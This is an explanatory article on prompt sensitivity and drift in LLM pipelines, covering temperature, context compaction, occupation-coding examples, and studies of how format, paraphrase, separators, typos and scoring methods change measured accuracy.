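# Prompt sensitivity and accumulated state in LLM pipelines

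## The parts of an LLM pipeline and which of them can change

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text. Researchers and companies build LLMs into pipelines, procedures that send a model one piece of text after another and use the answers as data. A pipeline can sort survey responses into categories, grade essays or score the output of another model. These are all measurements, and anyone who compares an early result with a late one assumes that the pipeline did not change in between.

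Two properties of LLM pipelines, prompt sensitivity and drift, put that assumption in doubt. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output or score changes when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing its meaning. Drift is an unintended change in a pipeline's behaviour over successive steps or over time. It often comes from accumulated state, the text and files that a pipeline carries from one step to the next. In *The Instrument That Changes Itself*, a textbook chapter for researchers, Webb defines the instrument as the model's fixed weights plus the changeable text the model receives, and builds a framework for research validity on that definition. The definition leaves out the settings under which a provider runs the model, which also matter. A fuller definition covers the whole procedure that turns an item into a measurement: model version, prompt, context and settings.

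### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from Stanford University course slides, the phrase "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The software running the model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

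The software can always pick the likeliest token, or it can sample, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If z(w) is the score that the model gives to token w, slides from the University of Washington define the probability of drawing w as

P(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(w′)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens w′. If Stanford's figures hold at T = 1, lowering T to 0.5 raises "all" from 44% to about 58%, and as T approaches 0 its share approaches 100%. For a labelling task this means that a model which gives the label "Other" a 10% chance for some item will, at T = 1, return "Other" in about one run out of ten.

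Researchers have often set the temperature to 0 to get repeatable answers. Anthropic tells customers moving to Claude Opus 5 that this setting never guaranteed identical outputs. Many current models no longer accept it. Opus models from 4.7 onwards reject any temperature other than the default, and so does Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*. An error message that a developer posted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows that one OpenAI model accepts only the default value of 1.

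Users of these models can usually still set the reasoning effort. Reasoning models generate intermediate text before the final answer, and the effort setting controls how much they generate. OpenAI gives different models different defaults. Anthropic changed a default between versions, so a request that doesn't specify whether to use reasoning runs without it on Opus 4.8 and with it on Opus 5. A researcher who changes only the model's name may therefore change the settings as well.

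### What a model receives, and what it retains

The context is all the text a model receives for one response. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual contents. It starts with the system prompt, a fixed block of instructions that the application places at the start of every request. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the system prompt is several hundred lines long. The turns of the conversation follow, alternating between user messages and the model's responses. Many applications also offer the model tools, such as reading a file or searching the web. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request, and the application carries it out and puts the tool result into the next input.

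The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can receive at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives sizes of 200,000 or 1 million tokens, depending on the model, and counts both the input and the answer being generated towards the limit.

The model retains nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's standard interface as stateless, meaning the application sends the full conversation with every request. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offer to store the conversation on their servers. This saves the developer from resending it, but the earlier text still goes into the model's input each time, and OpenAI bills for those tokens again.

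The history is only text, and whoever assembles the request decides what it contains. An application can shorten or reorder earlier messages. It can also insert answers the model never gave, because Anthropic lets developers write the earlier assistant messages themselves.

### The pipeline as a formula

Two lines summarise all this:

yₜ ∼ P(y | s, hₜ, xₜ; θ, v)

hₜ₊₁ = U(hₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

The step number is t, the current item is xₜ and the answer is yₜ. The sign ∼ means the pipeline draws the answer from a probability distribution. That distribution depends on the instructions s, the history hₜ, the item xₜ, the model's weights θ (the numbers that training sets) and the serving settings v, such as temperature and reasoning effort. The rule U computes the next step's history from the old history, the item and the answer.

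For example, *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discourse about ChatGPT, used an LLM to classify individual users by occupation, and its appendix reports the prompt. Here s is a short instruction to return a code from the US Standard Occupational Classification, or "NA" if the information is insufficient, and xₜ is one user's profile description. The weights θ are those of gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, a snapshot (a fixed, dated version of a model), and v includes a temperature of 0. The prompt has no place for a history. Two of the researchers checked the results for 200 random users by hand. If an objection from either researcher counts as an error, the model correctly identified whether a profile revealed an occupation in 93% of cases, and 84.8% of the occupations it assigned were reasonable.

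The simplest U appends the latest item and answer to the existing history. In long runs, the history eventually outgrows the context window. Some applications then delete the oldest messages, and others use compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version, usually a model-written summary. The provider also controls part of U. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models receive their reasoning from earlier turns again, but its earlier models did not. Claude models also differ from one another in this way.

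The formula separates four sources of change:

- Wording: someone edits s, or the template that wraps each item.
- History: hₜ grows, or the application trims or summarises it, so that two identical items meet different contexts.
- Model or service: θ changes because the provider replaces the model behind a name, or v changes because a default moves. An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a new version. The name claude-haiku-4-5, for instance, is an alias for a snapshot dated October 2025.
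- Chance: nothing changes, and a second draw from the same distribution still gives a different answer.

Changing one part of a pipeline can change another. Sonnet 5.5 splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 does. A pipeline that summarises its history at a fixed token count will therefore do so earlier after switching to Sonnet 5.5, so the switch changes the history as well as the weights.

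Complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the spring of 2026 show how hard it can be for users to tell the sources of a change apart. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes by the company. On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, a change in v. On March 26 it introduced a bug that, once a session had been idle for over an hour, discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn. This was a change in U, which users noticed as forgetfulness and repetition. On April 16 it added a length limit to the system prompt, a change in s that lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The changes did not affect the API, which developers use to call the models directly.

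The changes reached different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation", and the company's own evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first. The provider made all three changes, but the formula sorts changes by where they enter the pipeline, not by who makes them, so only the effort setting counts as a change of model or service.

### Three ways to build a pipeline

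How many items each source can affect depends on the design. The simplest design gives every item a fresh context with only the instructions and the current item. The history hₜ is then empty, so the order of the items cannot matter, and an odd answer to one item cannot affect the next.

Other pipelines run many items through one conversation. This happens by default when a researcher pastes records into a chat window one after another, and some researchers may prefer it, hoping that the model will treat borderline cases consistently. But the context for item 500 then includes the 499 earlier items and their answers. Even with s, θ and v held fixed, the answer to item 500 comes from a different distribution than if that item had come first.

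An agent calls a model repeatedly, carries out the actions that the model requests and adds the results to its state. Tirmazi and colleagues follow Codex through a request to fix an error in a file. The model first outputs a request to read the file, and the contents are added to the history. It then outputs a request for an edit, and the application changes the file on disk. The next request is to run the tests, and their long output pushes the history past the limit and forces a compaction. The compaction leaves the edited file unchanged. If fₜ stands for the files at step t, the state is now the pair (hₜ, fₜ), and emptying the conversation resets only hₜ. For example, an agent that codes survey answers might save a note such as "treat delivery riders as Other" to a file and read it three months later in a conversation that looks new.

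| Source of change | Fresh context for each item | One conversation for many items | Agent that also writes files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Affects every item after the edit | Affects later items, while answers given under the old wording stay in the history | As in one conversation; the agent may also edit its own instruction files |
| History | No effect | Grows with every item, so order matters | Grows with every step, and files carry it into later runs |
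| Model or service | Affects every item after the change | Same, and can also alter how the history is kept | Same, and the new model inherits files that the old one wrote |
| Chance | Affects each item separately | One unlucky answer can influence later ones | One unlucky answer can persist in a file |

Starting with a fresh context removes accumulated state as a source of variation and keeps random differences in one output from affecting later ones. Outputs can still change if someone rewords the prompt or replaces the model.

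### A running example: the growing "Other" category

In an example from Webb, a pipeline assigns occupation codes to replies from a quarterly survey about people's work, using "Other" when no category fits. The share of "Other" is about 3% for three quarters and 12% in the fourth, although the pipeline's code, configuration and input format are unchanged. The cause is unclear from this alone, but Webb adds that the provider had released a model update two weeks earlier, promising "minor performance improvements".

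An error of this size is plausible because occupation coding is hard. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) describes the input as job descriptions of two to four words, often ambiguous or misspelt, which coders must fit into hundreds or thousands of categories. Expert human coders agree with one another only 42–71% of the time, and the same coder may give the same description different codes in different sessions. With so many borderline cases, a slight shift in how readily a model falls back on "Other" could change the codes of many records.

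Each of the four sources offers an explanation:

- The wording may have changed outside the files under the team's control. If the pipeline fetches its list of categories from an external database at run time, an edit there alters the prompt while the configuration stays the same.
- The history may differ. If the fourth quarter brought more records and the pipeline uses one conversation, that conversation may have outgrown the window for the first time, and the summary may have lost a coding rule. An agent may have read back a note from the third quarter.
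- The provider may have pointed an alias to a new model version or changed a default setting.
- Chance may account for some of the rise, depending on the number of records. With 1,000 independent records in each quarter, the standard error of the difference between 3% and 12% is about 1.2 percentage points, so a gap of nine points is far too large. With 50 records the standard error is about 5 points, and such a gap would be unremarkable. In a single conversation the records are not independent, and the calculation understates what chance can do.

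The items xₜ may also have changed while the instrument stayed sound. New kinds of work may have appeared that the classification lacks, or the survey may have reached people who describe their jobs more vaguely. Changes in the data can also hurt accuracy. Langezaal and colleagues report that earlier automatic coding tools were right 46–79% of the time on data like those used to train them, but three of them were right only 17–26% of the time on other datasets. If the work itself has changed, a careful human coder given the same records would also put more of them under "Other".

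## Prompt sensitivity and how it is measured

Prompt sensitivity is the extent to which a pipeline's output changes when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. For example, a pipeline that assigns occupation codes to survey responses should return the same codes if someone replaces "Choose the occupation that fits best" with "Select the best-fitting occupation". If the survey team adds a category for delivery riders, however, the codes should change because the task has changed.

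### The definition and its hard cases

Prompt variants are versions of a prompt intended to mean the same thing. Prompt sensitivity is the variation in expected score across a set P of variants when the rest of the pipeline (the items, history, model version and settings) is held fixed. The expected score under variant p, written q(p), is the average over many repeated runs. If the pipeline produces labels and the correct ones are unknown, q(p) can be the share of items given a particular label, such as "Other".

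Averaging over runs keeps random variation out of the definition. A researcher who runs each variant only once measures prompt sensitivity and chance together.

Attackers also exploit the effect of wording, for instance to make a model break its safety rules. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, exclude attacks by considering only formats that a "non-adversarial user" might plausibly choose. Research on attacks also searches for the lowest-performing prompt, as they note, but it differs from sensitivity research in the variants it considers.

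Changes of meaning are harder to exclude. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats a variant as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to find it. Machine-written variants may not preserve meaning. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) checked about 5,000 machine-written paraphrases of instructions by hand and rejected 10% for one group of tasks and about 16% for another.

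Reordering the answer options usually passes the test, because the correct occupation is still correct when its letter changes from B to D. Lists with an option such as "none of the above" are an exception, because that option's meaning depends on its position.

It is less clear whether a shift of emphasis changes the task. "Use 'Other' only if no category fits" and "If no category fits, use 'Other'" state the same rule, but the first also discourages the label. When a job description is vague and has no agreed code, a test based on correct answers cannot show whether the two versions are equivalent. The team could give both versions to human coders. If the coders also use "Other" at different rates, the edit probably changed the task, and a model that reacts to it may be following instructions well.

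### Measures

Suppose five variants score 62, 71, 68, 55 and 70 on the same test. The mean is 65.2. The range, which Sclar and colleagues call the spread, is 71 − 55 = 16. The standard deviation is 6.7, and the worst-case score is 55.

The range and the worst-case score depend on how many variants the researcher tries, because an extra variant can widen the range but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the range by at least five points on about 17% of their tasks. The standard deviation doesn't automatically grow as variants are added, but it can hide one variant that scores very badly among many that score well.

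People who compare models care more about the order in which the models finish. Kendall's W measures how far m variants agree in ranking n models:

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model i receives, and R̄ is the mean of those sums. W is 1 if all variants produce the same order. If two variants rank three models in opposite orders, every model's ranks sum to 4 and W is 0.

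Two prompts can get the same total score but give different answers on individual records. Suppose each classifies 7 of 10 records correctly, but the first fails on records 1 to 3 and the second on records 4 to 6. The range in accuracy is 0, yet the prompts disagree on 6 of the 10 records. A researcher who then relates occupation to income would have different data under each prompt.

PromptSensiScore captures this by taking, for each item, the share of variant pairs in which one variant is right and the other wrong, and then averaging over items. In the example, the score is 0.6. The maximum score is 1 with two variants but only about 0.55 with twelve, so scores from studies with different numbers of variants are not directly comparable.

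Romanou and colleagues instead split the variance of correctness into two parts. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

where V(item) comes from some items being harder than others, and V(prompt) from the same item being right under one variant and wrong under another. In the ten-record example the total is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Six records have one right and one wrong answer, which gives each a variance of 0.25, so V(prompt) is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The prompt therefore accounts for 71% of the variance, although the two total scores are identical. This share can also be high for a model that rarely errs, because a few changed answers make up much of a small total.

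### Formats, paraphrases and worst cases

Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats for a prompt by varying the separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering style around labels such as "Passage" and "Answer". They sampled ten formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and tested open models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families. The median gap in accuracy between a task's best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

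In one extreme case, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy on a stereotype classification task from 4% to 83%. Most single changes moved accuracy by less than five points. The share that moved it by five points or more was 11% when the researchers scored the model by which valid answer it gave the highest probability, and 24% when they checked the text it generated.

Formats that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points, changing the format put the other model ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time.

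Mizrahi and colleagues varied the wording of the instruction. They used GPT-3.5 to write paraphrases, kept roughly 200 per task after a manual check, and ran each on 100 examples. They also tested paraphrases written by people and ran a smaller experiment on four OpenAI models. In all, the study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million instances. In instructions such as "Write a word that excludes the letter", replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average score of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

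On 15 of 25 tasks, two paraphrases ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This is weaker evidence of instability than it sounds, because each pair was the most extreme of the almost 20,000 that 200 paraphrases form. Kendall's W measures how closely the rankings from all the paraphrases agree. The rankings were unstable on ten simple language tasks, where W was between 0.27 and 0.54, and fairly consistent on fifteen harder reasoning tasks, where it was between 0.63 and 0.87.

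Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that the right measure depends on its purpose. A developer who will run one fixed prompt needs the best prompt's score, checked on new examples, while someone assessing a model in general needs the average score across prompts.

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write ten paraphrases of each whole user request, then corrected them by hand. A GPT-4 model judged each answer against a reference answer. Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 29.2%. Its win rate was 9.4% counting only its worst answer to each request, and 54.9% counting only its best.

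That gap of 45 points is much larger than Sclar and colleagues' median partly because Cao and colleagues chose the worst wording separately for each request. In the ten-record example, both prompts score 70%, but taking the worse answer for each record gives 40% and taking the better one gives 100%. Adding wordings also lowers the worst-case score, which for Llama-2-70B-chat fell from 21.0% with two wordings to 9.4% with eleven. The measure describes how badly an unlucky user can fare, but it is not very informative about a pipeline that sends every item through the same template.

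The worst wording of a request was hard to predict. It was almost never the same for all seven models. When Cao and colleagues showed Llama-2-70B-chat the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would help it answer better, its answer was correct 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Separators and typos

Test prompts often contain a few solved examples before the actual question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between those examples, trying 30 options that included a line break, a comma and a question mark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the highest and lowest scores differed by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. By choosing the character, the researchers could put any of the models they compared in first place.

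The effect varied greatly between tests. On ARC-challenge, a set of school science questions, the range for Qwen2.5-7B was only 1.8 points. Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are as sensitive as smaller ones, but their figures are mixed. Llama-3.1-70B had a smaller range than the 8B version on MMLU (16 points versus 18) and ARC-challenge (2.6 versus 5.8), but a larger one on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge (40 versus 29).

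GPT-4o had the largest range on MMLU, 45.6 points, mostly because of two characters. Its accuracy was 33% with a question mark, 49% with a colon, and between 61% and 79% with the other 28 characters. The standard rule for extracting answers failed on GPT-4o, so the researchers wrote their own. The range is therefore open to the objection in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that scoring methods inflate prompt sensitivity.

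Naming the separator in the prompt raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 28 points in every comparison Su and colleagues report. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect ambiguity in the prompt about where one example ended and the next began, in which case the variants were not fully equivalent.

Romanou and colleagues tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on a wider set of prompt edits. Word-level edits are typos, split or merged words and stray spaces. Padding puts extra characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. The edits also include paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the clean prompt to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

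| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The study's headline figure, a loss of up to about 21%, matches only the padding result for the smallest Llama model. For most models, typos did much more harm than paraphrases, which did little. Newer models may handle rewording well, but Romanou and colleagues suggest that LLM-written paraphrases may also use standardised language that is easy for other LLMs to process. In either case, the typo results matter for survey coding because misspelt job descriptions are common.

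Reasoning before answering helped only slightly, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average drop under three of the most harmful word-level edits from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

A single kind of edit changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases. Even a swap between two nearly tied models counts as a change, so this figure doesn't show how far the rankings moved. When the prompt had no solved examples, the correlation between the old and new rankings was lowest for padding with quotation marks or line breaks, at 0.63 to 0.67, and about 0.9 for split words and extra spaces around punctuation.

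Romanou and colleagues found that the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in correctness for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They treat these shares as upper bounds because they ran each variant only once, which leaves chance variation in the figures.

### Do higher scores go with greater stability?

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose as a general law that the better a model does on a prompt, the less its score varies when the wording changes. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, for a total of 132,000 prompts including the originals. Qwen-plus answered the prompts. Grok 4 Fast then served as an LLM judge (a model that scores outputs), grading the 11 answers to each instruction together on a scale from 1 to 100.

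For each instruction, Xie and colleagues computed the mean score y and the standard deviation x. The best-fitting line was

y = −1.083x + 93.60

with an R² of 0.70, meaning that the line accounts for 70% of the variance in the mean scores. It predicts a mean of about 88 for an instruction with a standard deviation of 5, and about 72 for one with a standard deviation of 20.

The correlation is strong, but the design would produce some of it even without a law. The scale stops at 100, so answers that average 95 have little room to vary. An occasional failure also lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. If eleven answers all score 90, the standard deviation is 0. If one of them drops to 20, the mean falls to about 84 and the standard deviation rises to 21.

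Some variants also fit the definition of prompt sensitivity poorly. Two of the ten deliberately made the instruction vaguer, and two surrounded it with irrelevant text. The judge saw only the original instruction, so it could mark down an answer that faithfully followed a vaguer variant. The judge's prompt also required different scores for even subtle differences between answers, which made a finding of stability less likely.

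When models are compared, however, higher accuracy doesn't always come with lower sensitivity. In Cao and colleagues' data, the average win rate rose from 19.5% for Llama-2-7B-chat to 29.2% for the 70B version, but the standard deviation across wordings also rose, from 13.3 to 15.6. *POSIX* (2024), which introduces an index of prompt sensitivity, reaches the same conclusion. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Xie and colleagues, who compare instructions rather than models, but they show that a model's accuracy can't be used as a measure of its stability.

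Xie and colleagues attribute stability to specialised terms ("validate function parameters" instead of "check the inputs") and to explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". An earlier study, *The language of prompting* (2023), found no correlation between performance and prompt length, word ambiguity or word frequency. This is a reason to test the newer claim experimentally, though it doesn't refute that claim, which concerns different features.

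Xie and colleagues built a program that rewrites prompts to include more specific terms and directions, and tested it on 2,000 samples in each of six kinds of task. The standard deviation fell in all six, so the answers became more uniform, but they improved in only four kinds of task and got worse in the other two. For writing code, the standard deviation fell by about 40% and the judge's mean score rose from 77 to 83. For creative writing and medical questions, the standard deviation roughly halved, but the mean fell from 79 to 73 in creative writing and from 83 to 81 in medical questions.

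### Why equivalent prompts produce different answers

An LLM receives the meaning of a prompt only through its wording. It turns the prompt's tokens into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and transforms them through a stack of layers. Two prompts with the same meaning but different tokens start as different vectors, and nothing in this procedure guarantees that they produce the same output.

Su and colleagues found that changing the separator in a list can change how a model distributes its attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of keys and values and asked for the value of one key. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They estimated that the correct key received 25% more attention when the separator was a line break than when it was a space.

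*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) gives a more general account using a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line. The argument has four steps.

1. At a given layer, a vector h represents the prompt. The remaining layers turn h into a probability π(y | h) for each possible next token y. For a fixed token, log π(y | h) is therefore a function of h.
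2. Two prompts with the same meaning give two vectors, h₀ and h₁. Their difference is Δh = h₁ − h₀.
3. The Taylor expansion links the difference in output to the difference in representation: log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) = ∇log π(y | h₀)ᵀΔh + O(‖Δh‖²). The gradient ∇ gives the rate at which the log probability changes with each component of h. The O term contains everything that the straight line misses.
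4. Liu and Chu drop the O term and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. This gives |Δlog π(y | h)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖.

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the effect of rewording. If it is close to zero, the two prompts must give the token almost the same probability. Liu and Chu computed it for 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank in the later layers, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near 0 to about 70, so the bound rose. They contrast this with an image classifier, where most layers moved pictures of the same class closer together. In their view, LLMs are sensitive to wording because they don't group equivalent prompts this way.

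Several results fit this account. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also tended to have a higher PromptSensiScore. Typos usually moved the vectors furthest, followed by spacing and capitalisation errors, then paraphrases. In Romanou and colleagues' results, word-level errors also reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did.

Liu and Chu also ran the model on one prompt and, at a chosen layer, replaced its vector with the one from an equivalent prompt. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the intervention, or a 12-fold difference in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the vector a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 at the halfway point, and to 0.73, about a two-fold difference, at three quarters. This is only weak evidence that Δh plays a causal role, because some decline towards the later layers is inevitable.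 In any model, copying the vector just before the output would make the two answers identical.

A larger gap in the argument is that a high upper bound allows two outputs to differ but doesn't make them differ. Two prompts can be far apart and still give the same answer if Δh points in a direction that has no effect on the token. The approximation is also reliable only when Δh is small, but the main finding is that Δh becomes large. At a distance of 70, the neglected term could be larger than the rest, and the inequality in step 4 may then fail.

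The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, but a distance of 70 is possible only between unscaled vectors. Part of the growth in Δh may reflect longer vectors in later layers.

The bound also covers only the next token. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before its answer, and a small change in a token's probability early on can lead it to a different line of reasoning. Liu and Chu leave multi-step generation to future work.

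## How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

A score depends on both the model's answer and the procedure that decides whether the answer is right, so either could be the cause when rewording a prompt changes the score. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that scoring procedures produce much of the sensitivity that earlier studies attributed to models. Later work confirms that poor scoring can create large false effects, but it also documents models that give different or unusable answers when the prompt changes.

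### How scoring can reject a correct answer

Suppose a survey response reads "I bring people food by bike", and the right code is option C, "Delivery rider". The model replies "C" under one prompt and "A delivery rider fits best, so C." under another. A program that takes the first standalone capital letter as the answer reads the second reply as option A and marks it wrong. If the model phrases 20 of 100 correct replies this way, its measured accuracy falls by 20 points, although it chose the right occupation every time.

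Real benchmarks contain errors like this. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test whose software took the first option letter in an explanation as the answer, which produced a 48-point gap between otherwise comparable models. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, report a similar error in their own software. Five small models averaged between 71% and 90% on the ARC-Challenge science questions. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, their scores fell to 10–20%, because the scoring rule checked for the answer only at the start of the reply or of its last line. Changing the rule alone removed most of the drop.

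Log-likelihood scoring computes how probable each answer option is as a continuation of the prompt and counts the most probable one as the model's answer, without using a written reply. It can also misidentify the model's answer. If the prompt asks for a sentence beginning "I have chosen option", a bare letter is an unlikely continuation, and small differences in probability between the letters may be a poor guide to what the model would have written.

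The wording of the options matters too. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording only the correct option raised log-likelihood accuracy on an easier set of science questions by about 8% to 14%. That probably overstates the problem, because the researchers used the highest-scoring paraphrase of each correct option, which would raise accuracy even if rewording changed scores only at random.

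### What changed when a judge did the scoring

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six benchmarks, three multiple-choice and three open-ended, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates differed in features such as the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format. The models always chose the most likely next token, so sampling added no variation.

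The researchers first used the usual scoring methods, log-likelihood for multiple-choice questions and text matching for open answers. They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and had it judge whether the reply matched the reference.

On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its mean accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores. This must be an error, because 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.)

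The models' ranking also became more stable. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two templates, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Usual scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Four open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Four open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | One open, three commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
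| MATH | All seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | All seven | Not available | 0.81 |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking of the open models still depended considerably on the template. Adding the commercial models raised the judged correlation to 0.90, perhaps because models of very different ability are easier to rank.

Stable scoring doesn't require an LLM. The usual method for MATH uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and it was as stable as the LLM judge. Switching to a judge also helped an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, cutting the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8.

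### Testing the argument

The case against the older scoring methods has four premises:

1. Rewording a prompt changes the form of a model's answers.
2. Log-likelihood scoring and text matching penalise some correct answers because of their form.
3. An LLM judge recognises correct answers in any form.
4. When a judge replaces the older methods, most of the variation across prompts disappears.

If all four hold, most of the measured variation came from the scoring and not from the content of the answers.

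A lenient judge could undermine this conclusion, since a model would appear perfectly stable if the judge accepted every answer. To check, Hua and colleagues had three students assess answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, for 10,800 assessments in total. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.92 between the judge and the students' majority verdict, but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where answers are short phrases about a story. Leniency therefore explains little of the result on most benchmarks. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge also made little difference.

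These judges had a reference answer to compare with. Judges that choose between two answers without a reference are more easily swayed by the wording of their prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent judge prompts favoured the same answer on only seven or eight of ten questions. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports statistically significant effects of prompt type for three models on all six of its datasets, which include tests of political views and values. These effects may not be large, but an answer key couldn't have removed them from the opinion questions, which have no reference answer.

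Log-likelihood scoring can also be the more stable method. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) compared it with exact matching of generated text on eight open models and 52 tasks. Scores from generated text varied more across prompt formats for every model. For Gemma-2-9B, the average standard deviation was 16 points with generated text and 1.5 with log-likelihood. One possible reason these results differ from those of Hua and colleagues is that the prompts included two solved examples, which showed the model what form its answer should take.

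A log-likelihood score can also stay stable when the model's behaviour changes. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) points out that the correct option only has to remain slightly more probable than the others, even if the text the model would write changes completely.

The students' assessments also show instability that isn't visible in the average scores. For 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48%. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. Because a question counts as changed even if only one template deviates, their conclusion is reasonable for benchmark totals, but not for research that analyses individual records.

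### When the output itself fails

Some reworded prompts produce output that no competent judge would accept. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a mathematics prompt that told models to put their answer in a box and used "ANSWER" as a placeholder. In 43.8% of cases, Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder instead of answering. Extracting the first boxed text instead of the last changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, because there was usually no other answer.

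*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reports a similar problem with another cybersecurity test. A placeholder in the test's prompt caused two of ten models to return mostly empty replies, one to copy the placeholder and one to continue the instructions. All four gave valid answers once the researchers removed it. This fault in the prompt changed the models' replies, not how they were scored.

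Karmakar and Chatterjee found another large effect after separating out their scoring error. They moved the instruction and the list of labels before the text to be classified, and asked for the answer after the text. Accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points for all five models on both a news-topic test and a film-review test. The same change had little effect on two reasoning tests.

Part of this drop may still come from missing or unrecognised labels. Mistral-7B fell from 88% to 43% on the film reviews, where guessing between "positive" and "negative" would give about 50%. A score below chance suggests many replies contained no label the software could recognise. Someone would have to read the replies to tell whether the model failed to answer or answered in an unexpected form.

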